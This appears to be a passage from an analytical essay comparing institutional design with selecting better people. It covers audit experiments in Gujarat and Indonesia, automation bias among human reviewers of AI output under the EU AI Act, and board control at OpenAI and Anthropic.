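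Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a related effect in a laboratory experiment, published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player decided how much money to pass to another, who received double the amount. The receiver could leave the choice open or impose a low minimum. Most players passed less when the receiver imposed a minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. A conscientious safety team might likewise put in less effort if its company logged every keystroke.

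These results are good reasons to avoid small fines and petty controls, but they don't show that oversight usually backfires. The Haifa fine was small, and parents did not risk losing their child's place. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, a higher minimum did less damage because it forced selfish players to pass on more. The studies in Gujarat and Indonesia measured the overall result, so their figures already include any crowding out, which was not large enough to cancel the benefit while the new rules lasted. Neither study tested what would happen after the checks stopped, which is when the Haifa result is most worrying.

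Crowding out can also affect people who are not under scrutiny. Besides announcing audits, Olken invited villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had little average effect on missing spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was also due. The paper argues that credible monitoring from above can discourage citizens from doing their own.

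Adding layers of oversight may improve AI safety less than it appears to. If a developer's engineers report fewer problems once an external auditor arrives, the auditor's findings will overstate the gain. The developer could count its staff's reports and ask the auditor to examine how it handled them. That would give the auditor a reason to rely on the engineers and the engineers a reason to keep reporting.

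### Gaming the target

People can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Before the reform in Gujarat, auditors tended to invent readings just below the legal limit, which probably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. In Indonesia, the auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not whom the officials had hired. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, a large difference given that only about 30% of all households had such work. Olken thought it more likely that favouritism had replaced some of the theft than that officials had hired relatives because they would work harder.

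The audits were still worthwhile if hiring relatives does less harm than stealing gravel. But an overseer who looked only at the accounts would have overestimated the improvement. Olken noticed the increase in hiring relatives because he had also surveyed households about who worked on the project.

The Gujarat bonus made gaming harder by rewarding auditors for agreeing with an independent measurement, so they had nothing to gain from reporting too little pollution or too much. But the formula averaged the differences for several pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one and understated another could apparently still score well. A company that pays its reviewers for every fault they find in an AI system's work would create a much cruder incentive, because the reviewers could earn more by flagging trivial faults.

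### More inspections, but little less pollution

Gujarat's regulator required audits and also inspected factories itself, but it had too few inspectors to visit them all as often as the rules prescribed. In another experiment there, researchers gave extra inspections to about half of 960 highly polluting factories, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The plan guaranteed each of these factories an extra visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-thirds chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Officials could not choose where the extra visits went.

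In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that compliance rose only slightly when inspections at these factories more than doubled. They suspected that the added inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. Those might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

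Someone who favours better people can fairly cite this as a case where officials' judgment outperformed a rule. But the extra inspections did not change what happened to a factory after a visit, and the regulator still reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a typical inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much as one in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to find an extreme polluter. Most of the extra visits therefore gave factories little reason to clean up.

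The 2018 paper also found that the regulator knew too little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random checks may therefore be more useful for testing auditors' reports than for assigning every inspection. An AI regulator could check a random sample of developers' safety reports and use the results to decide which companies to investigate closely. It would need staff who can recognise a dangerous system and will investigate a powerful company when the evidence points to it.

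## Can better reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Lawmakers who worry about AI mistakes often require a person to check the system's output. The European Union's AI Act does so for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It regulates both these reviewers and some of the conditions they work in.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supplier must enable these people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national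 law can waive this for policing and border control.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Competence depends mostly on whom the organisation selects, while authority and support are part of institutional design. The Act lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per case.

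These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though any intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit how far Article 14 applies to products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

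The same regulation weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to support "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

A company cannot avoid these rules by adding a reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's guidelines confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Some earlier laws had allowed companies to avoid regulation this way.

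### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithms.

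Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. People generally can't do the checking required, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

Some of the evidence that people are poor at checking AI systems comes from policing and the courts. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have the authority to overrule algorithms that assess defendants before trial, and they often do, but typically to detain people the algorithm would have released. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. However, Green cites one study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

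A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how human oversight can shift blame. Police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The force disciplined two officers, and its chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible than the officers, because they decided to use such a system. That seems right, though anyone who knew the 96% figure also had good reason to check the match.

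Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. The agency would first publish a report on whether the algorithm is reliable, whether the decision needs individual judgment, and whether people can oversee the algorithm in practice. To answer the last question, researchers would run experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

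The proposal is sensible, but it still depends on capable people. Someone at the agency has to design a fair test of a system the agency wants to buy, and the council has to understand the results. The proposal would also delay good algorithms along with bad ones, which matters if the officials the good ones would help are making many mistakes.

### Does experience protect against automation bias?

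Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If experienced people resisted this bias, an employer could prevent many of these errors by hiring them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

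In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. The table shows how readers with different levels of experience did in each study.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly after right advice | Mammograms rated correctly after wrong advice | Brain scans judged clear without AI | Brain scans judged clear after a false alarm |
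|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped. After wrong advice, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong. The most experienced readers of brain scans were not misled by any of the false alarms, though there were apparently only three such readers.

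In the mammogram study, the three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was right. An employer who compared would-be reviewers on ordinary work with a mostly accurate AI system would therefore see little difference between them, and would miss the ability that matters most, which is catching the system's mistakes.

Both experiments contained far more errors than a good AI system would make. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Using the AI improved pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it. They became less accurate in 32 readings, 12 of which met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. The trial suggests that automation bias may do little damage overall when the system is this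 accurate, but that is less reassuring for work where a single missed error could be a disaster.

### Training and warnings

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

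Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 28 points in each. A good deal of harm remained after the training, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every doctor had taken the course.

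In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a change in the information doctors see. The trial had 72 doctors with AI training, and again three of the six recommendations contained errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. This is good evidence that changing the information can improve the work of people who already have training.

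The gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, though ChatGPT had changed since then and the two figures are only roughly comparable. Researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes that all the models tend to make. A reviewer who learned to trust the green light could miss those shared mistakes more often than before.

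Information can also mislead reviewers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI system that cited medical sources for its answers. It raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, correcting 110 answers but turning 23 correct answers into wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

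The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to detect anyway. Still, the result makes sense, because a citation encourages the reviewer to check whether the source agrees with the AI, which is easier than checking whether the AI is right about the patient. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using AI for second medical opinions, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

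### Mistakes that a single case does not reveal

Expertise sometimes fails because the reviewer cannot see the mistake. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in an early summary that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

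The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The study's participants came from the professions that would do such checking, so hiring more of them would not obviously help. Switching to a fair AI system reduced gender bias, but not bias about nationality. Discrimination is often visible only across many decisions. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable until someone compares it with the recommendations for 500 men. An analyst with access to all the decisions could find the pattern more easily than the best reviewer of individual cases.

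### One thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. If an ordinary reviewer who spends a minute on each output catches 60% of the errors, they would find 12. A better reviewer who catches 75% would find 15.

Alternatively, the company could rank the outputs by risk and send the ordinary reviewer only the riskiest 200, which contain 16 of the errors. In the same total time, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each output and catches 90% of those errors, or about 14. But nobody reviews the remaining outputs, which contain the other four errors.

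Reviewers also reject outputs that are right. The table assumes that they do so 2% of the time.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer, all 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Better reviewer, all 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ordinary reviewer, riskiest 200 | 14 | 6 | 4 |

The better reviewer catches slightly more errors than the ranking. The ranking would catch more if it put 17 of the errors in the queue instead of 16, so the choice depends on fairly small differences in quality. It also depends on what happens to rejected outputs. If each wrongly rejected output leads to a wrong decision, the ordinary reviewer who reads everything corrects 12 mistakes and creates 20, so the company would do better with no reviewer.

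Adding a human reviewer may not improve on an accurate AI system working alone. *AI Consilium* describes randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. In one 2026 trial, the combination beat conventional resources but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

With the ranking in place, even a perfect reviewer could catch only 16 errors. To learn what the ranking misses, the company could add 100 random items from the remaining 800 to the queue. Any one sample has about a 40% chance of containing any of the four errors, but ten such samples would contain about five. The company could then study those errors to improve the ranking. This would be especially useful if the ranking relied on the AI system's own confidence, because such a ranking would leave the system's confident mistakes out of the queue.

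Ranking may also affect the reviewer's judgment. In the example, 8% of the items in the queue are wrong, compared with 2% of all outputs. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when their list contains more cancers than usual. A company should check that the 90% catch rate holds in the real queue before relying on it.

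### Designing the work

The evidence is mixed on the most obvious improvement, which is giving reviewers more time per case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. It did seem to make the bias more severe, as people under pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answers. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so extra time may achieve little unless reviewers use it to check something independently.

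One way to encourage this is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Green cites research in which this improved decisions. Recording an answer first is easier for a diagnosis than for a long piece of code, but before reading the code, a reviewer could at least write down which tests it must pass.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject an AI system's output and the willingness to use it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of breast imaging in which trainee doctors sometimes classified a scan correctly despite wrong AI advice. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

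Procedures can make reviewers more likely to agree with an algorithm. Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes one click. This could prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easy option for a tired reviewer. An agency could offset this by asking for written reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

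If the whole system is faulty, reviewers need more than the authority to reject single outputs. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argued in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that someone must have the power to suspend a system. A reviewer who has rejected the same mistake 40 times needs a quick way to reach that person.

A company could test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing outputs with known errors into the queue, recording who catches the errors, and removing the outputs before they do any harm. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Adding 20 such outputs to the 1,000 in the example would also roughly double the error rate, which might help reviewers stay alert.

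The company needs to plant enough errors to tell reviewers apart. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average will catch at least 15 out of 20 about one time in eight, and so look as good as the better reviewer. With 100 planted errors, that would almost never happen. Planting errors is an institutional reform that helps the company select better people, because it measures how well reviewers catch mistakes, which is hard to see in ordinary work with an accurate AI system.

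Reviewers need feedback on real decisions too, since they can't learn from errors they never hear about. Using a system for longer does not seem to be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Telling reviewers which of their past approvals were wrong might work better, though this needs testing.

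Reviewers need records to catch an AI system's mistakes. Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes organisations keep a system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum may be too short if an appeal against a refused benefit takes a year. Organisations should also report repeated mistakes to the supplier, because reviewers can catch them but usually cannot fix the system.

Paying reviewers per item can discourage even good reviewers from checking carefully. The MedPath entry for a 2025 trial in Pakistan lists time limits, fatigue and financial incentives for efficiency among the likely causes of automation bias. The trial did not test these causes, but an example shows why pay per item is a problem. Suppose a company pays reviewers £1 per item. A quick check takes one minute and catches 60% of errors, while a careful one takes five minutes and catches 90%. If one item in 50 is wrong, checking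 50 items carefully catches an extra 0.3 errors on average and costs the reviewer £200 in lost earnings. A bonus would have to be about £670 per extra error caught to make up for that.

In the ranked queue, where 50 items contain four errors, a bonus of about £170 would be enough. Paying by the hour would be simpler in either case. The company could then add a modest reward for accuracy on a mix of planted errors and outputs known to be correct, so that reviewers gain nothing by rejecting everything. It would need to watch for any loss of reviewers' own motivation to do careful work, because conscientious reviewers may resent constant tests.

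### The case for experienced judgment

Someone who favours better people could reply that all these measures depend on knowing what mistakes look like. A ranking finds outputs that resemble past errors, and planted errors are ones somebody has already imagined. When an AI system fails in a new way, the organisation needs a person who senses that something is wrong and can work out what it is.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* argues that companies spend too much on models and too little on people who can question and correct them, and sometimes push out the experienced staff they most need. Its example is a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who questions the bank's lending model and takes responsibility for correcting it. The bank could buy a better model next quarter, but would find it harder to get insight like hers.

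The article cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine cases out of ten. That amounts to roughly 570 correct overrides, which caught hundreds of blood clots that the tool would have missed. This impressive result is hard to reconcile with Green's broad claim that people override algorithms badly. But it doesn't show what share of the tool's mistakes the radiologists caught, which would be nearly all of them if the tool made 600 mistakes but less than half if it made 1,200. The article also concedes that seniority is "no shield" against automation bias.

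The scarcity of experts is also a reason to design their work carefully. Suppose a company has five batches like the one in the example, with 100 errors in total, and one expert who has time to check 1,000 items and catches 75% of the errors she sees. If she reads one whole batch, she catches 15 errors and nobody checks the other four batches. If she reads the 200 items ranked riskiest in each batch at the same speed, she sees 80 errors and catches 60. The ranking shows her four times as many errors, but it cannot replace the judgment she needs to recognize them.

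Institutional design can't easily produce experienced reviewers. Green cites an old finding that automating part of a job can cause people's skills to deteriorate. Junior staff who only approve AI output may never develop those skills. An organisation that will need experienced reviewers in ten years could have junior staff decide some cases without AI, with a senior colleague checking the results. This would be slower and would sometimes mean worse first drafts, so a manager under pressure to cut costs would probably drop it unless someone more senior had made it part of the job.

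## Can company structure restrain the people who run an AI developer?

Senior managers decide how reviewers work, and the board of directors is supposed to check those managers. In most companies shareholders elect the board, and shareholders usually want profit. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave control of the board to people with a duty to a public mission. OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

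### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors could not vote for those directors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

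Gioino reported that safety concerns were part of the reason the board acted, but an independent review later concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that worries about AI safety had not prompted the decision. The episode is therefore a better test of whether the board could replace its chief executive than of whether it could stop a dangerous product.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

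The argument about Altman himself continued. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found rival companies. The journalists described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors had taken the memos as proof that Altman was not trustworthy enough for so important a role.

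The following month a jury decided Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its nonprofit promise. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise or whether Altman was fit to run it.

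### Was the problem Altman or the board's position?

Anyone who thinks OpenAI had the wrong person in charge can cite the memos and the directors' testimony. Sutskever and Amodei had worked with Altman and could see things no outsider could. They also became his competitors, so their allegations call for some caution. Most employees evidently wanted Altman back, though many presumably stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

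But if Altman was the problem, the remedy was to dismiss him and choose someone else. The board had the legal right to do this and did, but its decision was reversed in less than a week.

The board's weak position explains the reversal better. The directors controlled a legal entity that was worth little without its staff and computing power. If the employees had left, they would have done much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a good reason to give in. Voters in Fearon's model face a milder version of this problem when an incumbent is able but lazy.

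The board also lacked information. It presumably depended on Altman for much of what it knew about the company, so his candour mattered a great deal. A board with its own staff, and with safety researchers who reported to it directly, would have depended on him less. A more candid chief executive would also have solved the problem, so the lack of information can be explained by either the company's structure or the person running it.

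Different people could also have changed the outcome. A less popular chief executive might have stayed dismissed. More experienced directors might have found a permanent successor, and talked to Microsoft and the staff, before announcing anything. But a safeguard that works only against unpopular leaders is of little use, because leaders who can win over staff and investors are the most able to escape a board's control.

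The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter see a precedent in the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. As Gioino recounts from their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever shares. The next year, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights.

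Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. The two cases suggest that a board should find out whether it can win a confrontation before starting one. But two cases are not many, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted.

### Did the restructuring help?

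The safety committee's power to halt a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Delaying one model would do the company much less harm and prompt fewer resignations, so executives have more reason to believe the threat.

But the committee has to learn about a problem in time to object. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

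Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's own stake in the company gives it another reason to want profits. Two directors are more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote.

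Fried has the opposite worry, that the foundation's directors are no more restrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect trouble from the present directors, whom he says Altman chose. But he thinks that a structure has to work for decades and that its designers should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Designers who follow Hume's maxim about knaves have to do much the same.

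### "The right billionaire in the room"

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the trial addressed the wrong question. In *Musk vs. Altman* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, he argued that both men assumed the future of AI depends on "having the right billionaire in the room". Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and restore the nonprofit, while Altman wanted it to vindicate the path he had chosen. Whoever won, safety would still have depended on one person's judgment.

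Gadinis has little faith in legal forms either. OpenAI had been a nonprofit, then a nonprofit with a capped-profit subsidiary, then a public benefit corporation, and in his view each form gave way under the company's need for capital. He would instead regulate how a developer makes decisions:

- **Policy choice.** The company sets its safety policies through a documented process, with expert advice, identified decision-makers and written reasons.
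- **Organised action.** Particular senior officers carry out the policies and answer for what happens when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability.
- **Monitoring.** The company audits its own compliance and reports the results to an independent and expert committee of the board. (The White House accord on AI also calls for board committees.)

Courts would enforce this through what Gadinis calls a "social business judgment standard". American judges already examine whether directors took their job seriously when selling a company or firing its chief executive, but they usually don't judge whether the decision was wise. Suppose a developer releases a model after its head of security warned that criminals could use it to break into hospitals. A court would ask who overruled the warning, on what advice and why, but would not decide whether the release was worth the risk.

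This would make warnings harder to ignore, because an executive who overruled one would have to sign a document that a judge might read. But a well-documented decision can still be reckless. NASA's engineers and managers recorded their reasons for accepting each new piece of foam damage. It is also unclear who would sue, since shareholders usually bring such cases and may have profited from the risk. And better procedures would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023, who lost because the staff and Microsoft would not accept their decision.

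### Why character still matters

The people who run a frontier developer make many decisions that outsiders never hear about. In one week they might decide how long to test a model, which odd result to investigate, and how much computing power to give the safety team. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that governance is similarly hard to judge from outside because companies don't have to publish much about it. Running such a company is therefore the kind of job for which Mansbridge recommends careful selection. Gadinis's proposal needs honest people too, since the company would audit itself.

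Learning about someone's character in time is difficult. The public learned what was in the OpenAI memos more than two years after the dismissal, and directors who saw them earlier still could not make the dismissal last. A board would do better to collect such evidence before it appoints a chief executive, when the staff's loyalty and the investors' money do not yet depend on that person. It could, for example, interview people who used to work for each candidate.

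### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, which Amodei founded with six others, is also a public benefit corporation. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October, describes two special shares that give their holders power over the company but no claim on its profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

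*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives the trust four of the seven board seats, though one of those appointments needs additional approval. The general vote fills the other three. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

The founders' share was a late addition. It gave Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders' 50.1% of the votes does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company.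 If they all keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% but still have 50.1% of the votes.

A majority of the founders decides how to use the special share. With all seven in place, four have to agree, but if only three were left, two people could control most of the general votes. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shares. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

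Public shareholders get one vote per share and split the remaining 49.9% of votes with other holders of ordinary shares, including the founders. Even if every public shareholder opposed a director the founders supported, the founders would win. Anthropic warned in its filing that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. They can sell their shares, and their votes would count if the founders deadlocked.

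Public shareholders would gain some influence after the founders' share disappeared, but only over the three board seats the trust does not fill. The board would also switch to staggered three-year terms then, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so replacing all three directors could take years.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Since the trust elects most of the directors, it could in principle install a board willing to replace the chief executive, but critics have long doubted that this power is secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay that predates the filing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal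 report, said the trust's rules were still undisclosed days before the filing.

As Fried described it in June 2026, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He expected the trustees to push the company in their preferred direction but back off if investors strongly objected, and he thought this made Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. Someone mainly concerned about safety could conclude the opposite, because the trust might be most needed for a decision that costs investors a great deal.

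The founders' share shifts power from investors to the founders. If ending the trust still takes a supermajority of general votes, nobody can reach one without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold another class of share, which carries votes only on limited matters. Anthropic planned to use these shares to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

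In 2023, OpenAI's board lost to a chief executive whose staff supported him. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's rules, a similar alliance there could win lawfully. That could make a crisis less destructive, since employees could vote instead of threatening to resign. But it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree, which is when the company would most need an outsider to disagree.

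The trust's majority has already proved fragile. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up most of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still vacant in early October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have prevailed if the directors had split along those lines. The trust was entitled to a majority and could have restored it by filling the vacant seat.

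### Which parts depend on the founders?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust works mainly through the directors it chooses. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Before the listing, however, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would have given its directors a chance to object.

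| Power at Anthropic | Who holds it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four of seven directors | The trust | Whom the trustees choose, and who succeeds them |
| Electing the other three | The founders | Whatever most of the founders want |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together | Whether employees would oppose the founders |
| Weighing profit against public benefit | The board | What counts as a benefit, and how much it is worth |
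| Running the company and releasing models | Executives | Most decisions, unless the board steps in |

The rules set who can vote and on what, and several groups must agree to change them. They specify much less about how anyone should use a vote. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and he thought this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

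The founders also keep some influence over later trustee appointments. The trustees must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of a new trustee. Most Nasdaq companies need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

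Critics also question whether the trustees have the right expertise. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Directors with a similar background can still ask why the company overruled a warning, and they can hire specialists. They would find it harder to notice that nobody had given a necessary warning.

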